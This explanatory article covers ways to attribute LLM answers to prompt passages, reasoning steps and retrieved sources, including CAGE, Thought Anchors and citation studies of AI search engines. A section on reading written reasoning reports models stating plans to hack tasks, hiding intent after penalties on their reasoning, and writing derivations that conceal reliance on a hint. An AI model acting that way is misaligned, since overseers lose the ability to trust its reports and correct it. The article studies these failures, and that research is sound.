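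A high constant shows that the model did not need the passages, but not whether it used them, because a remembered fact and a passage that states the same fact are substitutes, like passages A and B. An investigator could put a false year in the passages and see which year the model gives. That would show which source the model follows when the two conflict, but the model may behave differently when they agree.

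### When the answer depends on earlier steps

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, each new sentence depends on the sentences already written as well as on the prompt. Suppose the prompt has two sentences:

1. The station opened in 1945.
2. The library opened three years after the station.

Asked when the library opened, the model writes a reasoning step, "1945 + 3 = 1948", and then the answer, "The library opened in 1948."

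To explain the answer, an investigator deletes one prompt sentence at a time and recomputes the answer's probability, leaving the reasoning step in place. Neither deletion has much effect, because the model can copy "1948" from the reasoning. Suppose a method expresses these influences as shares:

| | From sentence 1 | From sentence 2 | From the reasoning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on the reasoning step | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
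| Influence on the answer | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the investigator looks only at direct influence from the prompt, the second sentence gets all the credit and the first gets none, although the model could not have found the year without it. The missing influence went through the reasoning step. To include it, we multiply the shares along each path and add up the paths:

- Sentence 1: 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45
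- Sentence 2: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

The investigator could instead delete a sentence and let the model write both new reasoning and a new answer. This measures the total effect of the deletion, while keeping the old reasoning measures only the direct effect. Because new reasoning varies from run to run, each deletion requires many runs.

### CAGE: adding up influence along paths

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, turned this calculation into a general method called CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations). It starts from any existing attribution method and applies it to every generated sentence, scoring the earlier generated sentences as well as the prompt. The result is a table T with a row for each generated sentence and a column for each possible source. CAGE replaces negative scores with zero and divides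 each row by its total:

Aᵢⱼ = max(Tᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(Tᵢₖ, 0)

Each Aᵢⱼ is the weight of an arrow from sentence j to sentence i, and arrows only run forward in the text. The total influence is

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where A contains the direct influences, A² the paths with one sentence in between, A³ those with two, and so on. I is the identity matrix. The sum ends because no path can be longer than the text. For the library's opening year, it gives the 0.45 and 0.55 calculated above.

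Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as a structured abstraction, not a direct reading of the model's computation, and it rests on strong assumptions. Cutting off negative scores hides any sentence that pushed the model away from its answer. Making each row add up to 1 always gives the prompt all the credit, even if the model recalled the answer from training. If deleting either of two sentences lowers the log-probability by only 0.01, each still gets a share of 0.5.

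The researchers tested CAGE on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five base methods and three datasets. The paper's headline figures, an average gain of 40% and a maximum of 134%, come from a measure called attribution coverage on school-level maths questions. They added distractor sentences to each question and counted how many of the original sentences received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. The largest gain was from 0.196 to 0.458.

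A completely uninformative explanation can get perfect coverage. In Walker and Ewetz's example, original and distractor sentences alternate. With three original sentences and two distractors, a method that scored every sentence equally would give each one 20%, which is within the permitted range of 17% to 50%. The coverage gains may therefore partly reflect CAGE's tendency to spread credit more evenly.

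Walker and Ewetz's deletion tests, in which they removed prompt sentences one after another, are better evidence.

| Test | Average gain over direct attribution | Maximum gain |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, maths questions | 40% | 134% |
| Deletion, maths questions | 16% | 37% |
| Deletion, multi-step questions and listing facts | 11% | 30% |

CAGE did better than direct attribution in all 80 deletion comparisons behind the last two rows, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185. Influence through earlier sentences therefore seems worth counting. Walker and Ewetz did not compare CAGE with methods such as ContextCite, so the results don't show that it is the best way to explain a reasoned answer. An arrow in the graph shows only that one sentence influenced another, so "1945 + 3 = 1948" would have the same incoming arrows whether the model added the numbers or recognised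 a familiar sum.

### Thought Anchors: which reasoning sentences mattered?

Researchers can also divide the reasoning itself into units. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured the importance of individual reasoning sentences in three ways. They used a 14-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek R1 and ten difficult maths questions that it answered correctly between 25% and 75% of the time. For each question they took one correct and one incorrect response, giving 20 responses that averaged 144 sentences each.

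In the first method, the researchers cut the response off just before a sentence and had the model continue from there 100 times. They also generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence. They discarded runs in which the model had simply written a similar sentence again, then compared the final answers:

importance = Σ p(a) × ln( p(a) / q(a) )

where p(a) is the share of runs ending in answer a when a different sentence took the original's place, and q(a) is the share when the original stayed. If 30% of the runs are correct without the sentence and 90% with it, and all the others give the same wrong answer, the importance is 1.03. If the sentence makes no difference, it is zero.

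One question was how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first considered 20. But the first 6 needs only three binary digits (110), so the correct answer is 19. The chance of a correct answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumped at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal. An older test, which interrupts the model and makes it answer at once, did not show this jump because the model had not yet done the calculation.

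Planning sentences, and sentences that expressed doubt or returned to an earlier step, had the most influence on the final answer, while calculations had less. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that once the plan is set, the calculations that follow are largely predetermined. A reader trying to find where an answer went wrong would therefore do better to check the plans before the arithmetic.

The second method uses attention weights. The researchers looked for "receiver heads", which are attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences, and measured how much attention each sentence got from them. The third method blocks all attention to one sentence, in every head and layer, and measures how much the model's token probabilities change in each later sentence. Only resampling and blocking measure causal effects, because the attention-weight method observes the model without changing anything.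 Resampling captures the total effect of a sentence, while blocking is meant to isolate its direct effects.

| Comparison with the resampling results | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Attention from receiver heads | 0.22 |
| Blocking attention, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 |
| Blocking attention, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 |

Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations for blocking substantial, since the two methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. The correlations are still too low for one method to replace another. Resampling and receiver heads gave more similar results when sentences were grouped by kind, with both ranking planning and self-doubt above calculation. An investigator could reasonably conclude that plans tend to matter in this model, but a lot of attention to a particular plan would not show that it mattered.

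Each method also has known faults. The attention a sentence gets from receiver heads depends partly on its position in the text, and blocking attention puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. None of the three methods fully accounts for sentences whose conclusions the model would have reached by another route. The study was small and covered only mathematics.

### Can't one simply read the reasoning?

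Many researchers treat the steps a model writes out as an account of its reasoning, which would make it unnecessary to reconstruct those steps from input scores. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on written reasoning from April 2024 to June 2025, and judged that 21.7% relied on it to interpret or oversee the model. The share was 40% among the 35 medical papers.

One reason to read a model's written reasoning is that it is part of what produces the answer, unlike an explanation the model writes afterwards. Another is that it often reveals misconduct. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models planning to cheat on a task often stated their intention, in phrases such as "Let's hack", and that a second model could flag this.

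The prompt can influence a model's answer without going through the reasoning it writes out. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats reasoning as faithful if information flows from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer. In the paper's example of unfaithful reasoning, a misleading hint in the prompt changes the model's answer, while the reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions the hint.

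In experiments, models often use a hint without acknowledging it. Barez and colleagues cite a study that put a suggested answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another case, Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation with an intermediate value of 0.8, apparently from the cosine. An analysis of its internal features showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing 0.8 because 4 divided by 5 is 0.8. Anthropic's post *tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes the model as deciding on the number first and then finding steps that led to it. Even a simple deletion test would have been more informative than the derivation, because removing the hint would probably have changed the answer.

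Barez and colleagues acknowledge other researchers' warning that hint tests can overstate the problem. The tests also depend on an artificial cue. However, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes failures without planted hints, including models that answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" Its own experiments, which change the prompt and check the model's behaviour, found reasoning that omitted important parts of the decision. Such reasoning may contain no false statements, but a reader still could not use it to predict what the model would do.

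Models differ widely in how much their answers depend on the written steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed steps and recorded how often the answer changed. On reviews with conflicting cues, such as "terrible acting but beautiful story", removing a step changed the answer 35% of the time for Claude Opus, 30% for GPT-OSS-120B and 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2. For MiniMax-M2.5, the figure was at least 66% on every task. The paper calls the first three models' reasoning "decorative" on ordinary tasks. That may go too far because, like leave-one-out, the test can miss the influence of a conclusion that the model states twice, since removing one copy leaves the other. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) instead inserted errors into the reasoning and checked whether the model followed them. It concludes that the causal role of the reasoning depends on task difficulty.

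Training can make the written reasoning less informative. OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and could make a model hide its intent. Someone who read only that model's reasoning could wrongly conclude that its behaviour had improved. Google avoids training its models directly against the systems that monitor them so that written reasoning stays useful for monitoring, according to the Gemini 4 Argon safety report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

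However, showing the reasoning to graders does not always do measurable harm. OpenAI later disclosed that some of its training had accidentally let automated graders see the reasoning of the models they were scoring, and presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Someone who reads only the reasoning cannot tell which kind of training a model has had. In *Pando*, the false explanations that models were deliberately trained to give were stated just as confidently as the true ones.

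### Testing a stated reason

Attribution can't recover a model's procedure, but it can test a claim about influence. *Position* (2026) describes a check in which an investigator changes the factor in the prompt that the model described as decisive in its reasoning, then sees whether the model behaves as that reasoning implied. Suppose a model refuses a loan and cites the applicant's low income as the cause in its reasoning. The investigator raises the income from £18,000 to £60,000 and runs the model several times. The model must write new reasoning each time, since it could copy its earlier conclusion if the old reasoning were kept. If it refuses just as often as before, the stated reason had no influence on the decision under that change.

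That result applies only to the change the investigator made. The applicant may also have missed several payments, and either problem alone could have been enough for a refusal. The investigator should correct the missed payments alone, and then both problems together. If only the combined change leads to an approval, the low income did matter, because it was enough for a refusal even without the missed payments. If the model still refuses after both are corrected, some other factor is enough by itself, and further changes to the prompt may reveal it even though the reasoning never mentioned it.

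A model's description of its procedure can pass this kind of test and still be false. If Claude 3.5 Haiku carried the one when adding 36 and 59, as it claimed, then changing 59 to 58 should change its answer to 94. But the model would also answer 94 if it combined an estimate with the last digit, or recalled a memorised sum.

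## Why does explaining the answer leave the choice of sources unexplained?

In the loan example, the applicant's income was part of the prompt, so the investigator could change it and see whether the decision changed. When an AI search engine answers a question, most of its prompt comes from an earlier search, and an attribution can't explain why that search returned some documents and left out others.

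The choice of sources can matter as much as how the model uses them. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) submitted 712 queries about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and ran the cited pages through a detector of AI-generated text, which flagged about 16% of them. An attribution might show that an answer depended on one of the flagged pages, but the user would still not know why the engine picked it over a page written by a person.

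### From question to citation

Source selection usually takes six steps:

1. Rewriting: the system decides whether to search, and turns the question into one or more search queries.
2. Retrieving: a retriever compares the queries with a collection of documents and returns a pool of candidates.
3. Ranking: the system scores the candidates and puts them in order.
4. Cutting: it keeps the top few and drops the rest.
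5. Reading: the language model receives the text that is left, often in short extracts.
6. Citing: the answer links to some of the documents that the model read.

*LIT-RAGBench* (2026) treats rewriting as a function of its own, so the retriever receives the rewritten query and never sees the user's question. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, use a simpler notation with only two functions:

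𝒟 = RET(q, ℬ)

y = GEN(q, 𝒟)

Here q is the question, ℬ is the whole collection, 𝒟 is the set of retrieved documents and y is the answer. RET is everything up to the cut, and GEN is the generator. The script letters distinguish ℬ and 𝒟 from passages B and D in the example below.

Prompt-level attribution scores the documents already in the prompt and holds 𝒟 fixed. For every subset S of 𝒟, its payoff is

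v(S) = target score of the answer under GEN(q, S)

Neither RET nor ℬ appears in this formula, so the scores would be the same whether the system had chosen the documents carefully or drawn them at random.

The question affects the answer in two ways, because both RET and GEN use it. Deleting a word from the question in the prompt changes only the generator's copy and does not repeat the search. The town's name may hardly matter once the prompt contains three passages about its library, but without the name the search might have returned passages about other towns. The name's attribution score would leave out its effect on the search.

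Methods designed for search systems have the same limit. Randl and colleagues compute Shapley values over subsets of the retrieved documents and use a separate method to explain the retriever. *MaxShapley* (2025) divides credit among the sources of a generated answer by splitting the answer into key points, scoring how well each source supports each point, and computing exact Shapley values from those scores. If someone used the results to pay publishers, a publisher whose page was almost selected would get nothing, as would one whose page was irrelevant to the question.

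### The passage that missed the cut

Suppose the collection in the library example contains a fourth passage, D, which gives a different opening year. (This is not the passage D from the earlier example about hedging.) The retriever scores all four passages, and the system keeps the three with the highest scores.

| Passage | Content | Retrieval score | In the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | States the year | 0.82 | Yes |
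| B | States the same year | 0.80 | Yes |
| C | Bus routes | 0.74 | Yes |
| D | States a different year | 0.73 | No |

With A, B and C in the prompt, the probability of the original answer is 0.9, as before. If D were in the prompt with A or B, the contradiction would lower it to 0.4. With neither A nor B, the probability is 0.1 whether or not D is there.

Deleting A from the prompt leaves the probability at 0.9, because B still states the year. If A is deleted from the collection instead, the system searches again and puts B, C and D in the prompt, and the probability falls to 0.4. An investigator who wants to know what would happen if the newspaper took its article offline needs the second experiment, because the first would give the wrong answer.

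| Passage | Drop if deleted from the prompt | Drop if deleted from the collection | Shapley value in the prompt | Shapley value in the collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.44 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.44 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.13 |
| D | – | 0 | – | −0.21 |

Passage C, about bus routes, contributes nothing to the answer, so every prompt-level method gives it a score of zero. But C takes the third place in the prompt, which would otherwise go to D, so its presence in the collection protects the answer.

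Passage D was not in the prompt, so it has no prompt-level score, and deleting it from the collection changes nothing. Its effect appears only when another passage is missing or the system keeps four passages instead of three.

For the last column, the players are all four passages in the collection, and the payoff is the probability of the answer after the system searches the passages that are left. D now gets a negative score because it lowers the probability in most of the subsets where A or B is present. C gets a positive score because it keeps D out of the search results. Shapley's formula can therefore cover source selection if the investigator chooses the right players and repeats the search for each subset. Nobody can do this for the whole web, and an outsider can't delete pages from a search engine's index.

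Even these collection-level scores don't explain why the retriever scored C at 0.74 and D at 0.73. The gap is so small that a slightly different query might reverse it, and the probability of the answer would then be 0.4. To explain the gap, someone would have to examine the query and the retriever.

### Text the model never read

Attention weights also give no information about passage D, because it is not in the text that the model processes and so has no key, value or weight. This is different from a weight of zero, which would mean that the passage was available and the head did not draw on it.

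If a language model writes the search queries, attribution can help explain the rewriting step. Because a query is generated text, an investigator could delete words from the question and see which ones led to a particular search term. But the search index determines which results are returned, and the language model's attention weights contain no record of that selection. Many retrievers are also transformers, but their attention weights describe a different computation, and outsiders usually can't see them.

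### When one search leads to another

Some systems search several times, and what they read in one round affects what they look for in the next. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the example of a question about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The first search returned a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The model put her name into its next query and found her party in the results.

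Suppose a model finds a second passage only because of the first. If an investigator deletes the first passage from the final prompt and keeps the second, the answer may hardly change. The score then misses the first passage's indirect influence through the search, just as it misses the influence through a written reasoning step in the earlier example.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues measured this kind of influence by deleting one passage at a time and letting the system continue from that point with new searches. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, most of which require combining facts from two documents. Their score for each deletion combined the changes in the quality of the answer, the results of the next search and the number of turns. They also tested whether each passage on its own helped a model answer the question.

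The two measures were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.026 over 23,322 observations. In 35.7% of cases, a passage was useful to the search by the combined score but useless on its own. This percentage is not very informative, because only 3.3% of passages were useful on their own, so nearly all of those that helped the search had to fall into this group. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculate that the figure would have been 35.6% if the two measures had been independent.

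Some of those passages may also have been unnecessary, since deleting a passage slightly improved the final answer on average. Many of the individual effects may therefore show how easily a small change sends the search in another direction, rather than how valuable the passage was.

There is more direct evidence that documents steer later searches by supplying names. Names that were more common in relevant passages than in irrelevant ones appeared in the model's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant passages. But Mukhopadhyay and colleagues could not confirm that the names came mainly from the passages they had classed as useful only to the search.

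Their experiment also differs from deleting a passage from the collection. They removed one of the ten passages in a set of results and left the model with nine, whereas deletion from the collection would have let the eleventh take its place. In the library example, their method would remove A without adding D.

### Being retrieved and being chosen

Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, separates the probability that an engine cites a page into two factors:

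P(cited) = P(exposed) × P(cited | exposed)

A page is exposed if it gets far enough through the search to be available for citation. Suppose two engines both cite a page 60% of the time when it is exposed. If the first engine exposes the page in half of runs and the second in one run in 20, the first cites it in 30% of runs and the second in 3%.

An experiment that gives a model a fixed set of documents makes P(exposed) equal to 1. Even if it accurately measures how the model chooses among those documents, it doesn't show how often a real engine would cite them. Prompt-level attribution has the same limitation because it also starts from a fixed set of documents.

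Tannenbaum, whose company monitors citations in AI search, compared four engines on 15 commercial prompts on a single day in June 2026. When two engines answered the same prompt, they cited no page in common 84.9% of the time. All the prompts were about one type of software, so the figure may not apply to other subjects. The comparison used only the final citations, so it can't show whether the engines retrieved different pages or retrieved similar pages and cited different ones.

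### What a replay of the searches showed

To separate these possibilities, an investigator has to see what an engine retrieved. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) did this for ChatGPT. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions every day for 90 days, from June to September 2026, and collected 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations. Most of the questions were about home internet service in the United States, and a smaller set was about specialised business software.

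The researchers first looked for page properties associated with more citations. Across all websites, pages with a block of frequently asked questions had 18.1% more citations than pages without one. Among pages of the same website, those with a block had 3.4% fewer citations, a difference that was not statistically significant. The comparison across websites was misleading because such blocks are more common on websites that engines cite often for other reasons. Citations were most reliably associated with how closely a page's title or its best paragraph matched the questions.

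All the page properties together explained only 2.8% of the variation in how often ChatGPT cited different pages of the same website. Chance was not the main reason for the rest, since Chen and Koudas found a correlation of 0.82 between citation counts from all the engines on odd days and on even days.

Between the end of the collection and 7 October, they sent the 651 questions about internet service 13 times through the companies' APIs, the interfaces that let programs use a model. For ChatGPT, the API returned the search queries and a ranked list of the pages found. All 22,315 citations in these runs were to pages on the lists. On average, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question and cited three.

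| Position in ChatGPT's own ranking | Share of pages cited |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43.8% |
| 6 to 10 | 12.2% |
| 11 to 20 | 3.5% |

For each page, Chen and Koudas recorded how often the replayed searches returned it and how often it was in the top five. These two numbers explained 32% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same website, compared with 2.8% for page properties. When they shuffled the numbers among pages of the same website, that share fell to 0.05%. For the business software, retrieval explained 30% and page properties 10%, but with far fewer pages, the difference was not statistically significant.

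The comparison slightly overstates the importance of retrieval. An engine has to retrieve a page before it can cite it, so a measure of retrieval is bound to predict citation better than the page's length or headings do. The result shows at which step most of the explainable differences arise, but not why the engine retrieved one page and not another. Similarity between a page and the queries explained little of ChatGPT's ranking, and Chen and Koudas conclude that the ranking depends on signals they could not observe.

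The choice of sources is hard to explain partly because the searches keep changing. ChatGPT typically turned a question into about four queries, which kept 43% of the question's words. It added the current year to 23% of the queries and a brand the user had not mentioned to 28%. In two runs of the same question on the same day, the queries overlapped by only 2.7% and the cited pages by 15%. An ordinary search engine would not help much either, since 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same queries.

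This instability makes it hard to test a whole search system by deletion. If a publisher takes a page offline and the engine then cites different sources, most of the change might have happened anyway. The publisher would need many runs before and after the deletion to detect its effect. Prompt-level attribution avoids this noise by holding the retrieved documents fixed, but that also prevents it from measuring how a deletion affects the search.

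The model's stored knowledge also affected the search. Chen and Koudas asked the model behind ChatGPT, with search turned off, which brands it would recommend for each question. ChatGPT included a brand in its search queries in 67% of cases when the model had recommended it, and in 11% when it had not. A page can therefore have an advantage before the engine retrieves anything, because the model's stored knowledge already includes the company the page is about.

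Controlled experiments showed that the order of sources can also affect citations after retrieval. The researchers gave the models eight real sources for each of 100 questions and rotated their order. ChatGPT's model cited a source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when the same source came last. Gemini's model showed no such preference. The ranking therefore influences ChatGPT's citations by determining both which documents get into the prompt and their order. Prompt-level attribution normally takes that order as given too.

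In another experiment, the models ranked five products from written profiles, with the brand names either hidden or shown. For ChatGPT's model, showing the names changed which products reached the top three about twice as much as repeating the prompt did, and for Gemini's, about three times as much. Even when the prompt stated that the names were random and meaningless, ChatGPT's model placed the same profile in the top three in 80% of its answers under one name and 39% under another.

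The study used small models, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, through APIs that may not behave like the apps most people use. All the questions were commercial, in English and about the American market, and the replay did not include Perplexity. Apart from the controlled experiments, the results are associations, so they don't prove that changing a page would change how often ChatGPT retrieves it. The finding that retrieval precedes citation is probably the safest to generalise, although it depends on the API's lists being complete.

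### Pages visited but not cited

Such lists have sometimes looked incomplete. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 13,929 answers from 11 search models in March and April 2025. They compared the pages in each model's search log with those cited in its answer.

| Median per answer | GPT-4o | Gemini | Perplexity's Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages visited | 2 | 4 | 10 |
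| Pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Visited but not cited | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Strauss and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o appears to cite every page it retrieved only because OpenAI had removed most of the uncited pages from the log. They point out that 7% of GPT-4o's citations were to pages missing from the log, though the model could also have learned those addresses in training. The models are now out of date, and the 26 consulted pages in the 2026 replay suggest that OpenAI's API now discloses more of what it retrieves.

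Strauss and colleagues describe uncited pages as content that the engines exploited without credit. This assumes every page in the log was relevant and that the model drew on it. But an engine may retrieve a page that has nothing useful in it and leave it out of the answer. Deleting the page's text from the prompt would help distinguish these cases, but the logs only show that the engine visited the page.

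As the Berlin example showed, a citation is not proof of use either. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (Zhang, He and Yao, 2026) therefore measures separately how many pages an engine cites and how much each page seems to shape the answer. ChatGPT cited about 7 pages per prompt, compared with 12 for Google and 16 for Perplexity. However, its cited pages had an average influence score of 0.27, against about 0.06 for the other two. The score combines how often and how early the answer refers to a page with how much of their wording matches. Because it measures resemblance, it can't show that the answer would have been different without the page.

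Missing citations can also make a deletion experiment misleading. Suppose the library system reads A, B and C but cites only A. An outside investigator rebuilds the prompt from the citation, deletes A, and sees the probability fall from 0.9 to 0.1, so the answer seems to depend entirely on A. But the real prompt also contained B, and deleting A from it would have changed nothing. If an engine reads 26 pages and cites three, an investigator who has only the citations could easily make this mistake.

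Audits that start from the finished answer have a similar problem. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) measures several kinds of citation failure in AI search but acknowledges that it can't identify which stage of the process caused them.

### Can Shapley values divide credit among the components?

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that Shapley values can't explain the whole system by treating its components, instead of the documents, as the players. A Shapley value requires a payoff for every subset of players. When each component needs the output of the one before it, they write, most subsets are undefined or trivially unsuccessful. For example, a ranker can't rank documents until a retriever has found them.

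A system that produces no answer has a success rate of zero, which can be used as its payoff. For example, a search system might have a query rewriter, a retriever, a ranker and a generator, and answer 80% of questions correctly with all four but none if any is missing. The payoff is 0.8 for the full set and zero for the other 15 subsets. The component added last gets the whole 0.8, and each is last in a quarter of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.2.

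Zhu and colleagues also object that the components complement each other instead of making separate, additive contributions. This doesn't prevent the calculation either, because in the library example A and B had Shapley values even when the model needed both.

The real trouble is that the result is useless for diagnosis. Suppose the four components do their jobs correctly and independently at these rates:

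| Component | Success rate | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Query rewriter | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| Retriever | 0.85 | 0.2 |
| Ranker | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| Generator | 0.97 | 0.2 |

The rates multiply to 0.8. The retriever fails far more often than any other component, but they all have the same Shapley value. An engineer would learn more from checking each step's output. Zhu and colleagues are therefore right that Shapley values can explain such a system poorly, but their reason is mistaken.

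Shapley values are more informative if the investigator replaces components with weaker versions instead of removing them. Yang, Huang and colleagues did this in *Who's the MVP?* (2025) for agents with modules for planning, reasoning, acting and reflecting. Llama 3 8B ran each module by default, and the model under test could take over any combination of them. All 16 combinations could attempt the tasks, so every subset had a defined value.

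For example, in a search system, an old retriever might find the necessary document for 40% of questions and a new one for 80%. Given that document, an old generator might answer correctly 90% of the time and a new one always.

| Components | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Both old | 0.36 |
| New retriever only | 0.72 |
| New generator only | 0.40 |
| Both new | 0.80 |

The Shapley values of 0.38 for the new retriever and 0.06 for the new generator correctly show that the retriever was the better upgrade. Someone looking for the cause of errors could still misread them, because the retriever has by far the higher score but causes every remaining failure in the new system.

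Some components can also be left out. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) ran all 32 combinations of five agent components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. With Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, tool use had a Shapley value of 0.177 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. Planning had a value of −0.029, so it made the agent slightly worse on average. Combinations without tool use could still be scored, though they did poorly, with accuracy between 0 and 0.099. The values also depended on the task, since reflection had a value of 0.004 on HotpotQA and 0.065 on school-level maths questions.

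Both experiments measured average performance over many tasks. Such averages can help a developer decide which retriever to install or whether an agent needs a planning module, but they can't explain a single choice, such as why the retriever ranked the bus routes above the passage with the conflicting year.

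## What evidence can explain why a source was chosen?

In the library example, passage D, which gives a conflicting year, was left out of the prompt because the retriever scored it at 0.73 and passage C, about bus routes, at 0.74. Attribution can help explain that gap because a retrieval score is a single number the retriever computes from text.

### Which words produced the retrieval score?

Many retrievers are dense, which means that a neural network turns the query q into one vector, e(q), and each document d into another, e(d). The retrieval score is the dot product of the two:

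s(q, d) = e(q) · e(d)

An investigator who has the network's weights can divide this score among the words of the query or the document with integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It adds up the gradients of the output f along a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a text with every word blanked out, to the real input x. The score of feature i is

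IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. For text, the features are the entries of each token's embedding, and a token's score is the sum over its entries. All the scores together add up to f(x) − f(x′).

Suppose a passage's retrieval score is 0.8 × x × y, where x is the strength of the town's name in the passage and y is the strength of the word "library". Both are 0 at the baseline and 1 in the real passage. The gradient for x is 0.8 × y, which is 0.8 at the real passage but averages 0.4 along the path from the baseline. Plain gradients would give each word 0.8, for a total of 1.6, twice the retrieval score. Integrated gradients gives each word 0.4, for a total equal to the retrieval score.

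In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over many small steps. Randl and colleagues used 100 steps to explain two dense retrievers, DRAGON and Arctic Embed 2. Of the four baselines they compared, replacing each word with the retriever's token for an unknown word worked best. On a deletion test with 200 questions, where random attributions score 0, integrated gradients scored 0.73 for Arctic Embed 2. LIME and KernelSHAP both scored 0.69, and plain gradients scored −0.18, which is worse than random. For DRAGON, integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP scored almost the same.

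These scores explain one document's total. To explain why C outranked D, the investigator can attribute the gap between the two totals. Because integrated gradients is linear, each query word's share of the gap is its score for C minus its score for D. With invented scores and a baseline of zero, the result might be:

| Query word | Score for C | Score for D | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
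| The town's name | 0.40 | 0.31 | +0.09 |
| "library" | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| "opened" | 0.04 | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| Total | 0.74 | 0.73 | +0.01 |

Only the town's name favoured the bus routes, perhaps because the timetable repeats it at every stop. The investigator should test this by removing some of the repetitions and scoring C again. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers integrated gradients, so the attribution scores alone don't guarantee that removing repetitions would lower the retrieval score.

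### Explaining an order

A feature can raise every document's score without affecting the order of the documents. Suppose an employer's software ranks job applicants, and everyone on the list meets the minimum requirements. Meeting them is essential for a high score, but it can't explain why one applicant ranks above another.

Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024), in *RankingSHAP*, therefore compute Shapley values for the ranking as a whole. Their method hides the same features in every document by substituting values from other data, ranks the documents again, and turns the new ranking into a single payoff. One such payoff is Kendall's tau, which compares the new order with the original:

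τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If hiding the town's name in the query changed the order of the library passages from A, B, C, D to A, B, D, C, five of the six pairs would keep their order and τ would be 0.67. But D would replace C in the prompt. To find out why D was originally left out, an investigator should use D's position as the payoff, which the method also allows.

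Heuss and colleagues tested RankingSHAP on an invented hiring model whose rules they knew. When all the applicants met the requirements, ordinary SHAP still scored the requirements as important, while RankingSHAP scored them close to zero. RankingSHAP was also the only method tested that gave the applicants' university more weight than usual when the model penalised a strong applicant from a particular university.

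The researchers also used two real ranking datasets, with 46 and 136 numerical features per document. They compared each method's scores with a more precise estimate of the Shapley values that RankingSHAP approximates. This test favours RankingSHAP and shows how well it approximates those values, but not whether they are the best explanation of a ranking.

Passages of text don't have matching columns that an investigator could hide in all of them at once. But they share a query, so the method could be adapted by treating the query words as features.

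### What would have brought a missing document in?

Someone whose page was left out may care more about what would have changed the result. *CREDENCE* (2023) presents a tool that searches for small edits to a document that would lower its rank, and small edits to the query that would raise it. *A Counterfactual Explanation Framework for Retrieval Models* (2024) looks for words that would raise a document's rank if added to it.

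Adding the town's name to passage D once more might be enough to move it above C. This would show that the extra mention was sufficient, but not that its absence was the only reason for D's rank. Adding "opened" to D or removing a few words from C might work just as well.

These edits are informative only if document D was lost at the ranking step. It might instead have been missing from the index, or a second ranking model might have removed it later. The investigator needs to find out where D was lost before trying to explain why.

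### Do the retriever and the generator favour the same documents?

A document can reach the prompt for one reason and influence the answer for another. Randl and colleagues built the RAG-E framework to study both steps. It applies integrated gradients to the retriever and approximate Shapley values to the generator, with the documents as players. They tested it on 400 questions from three datasets, using the two retrievers above, three generators with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and ten documents per prompt.

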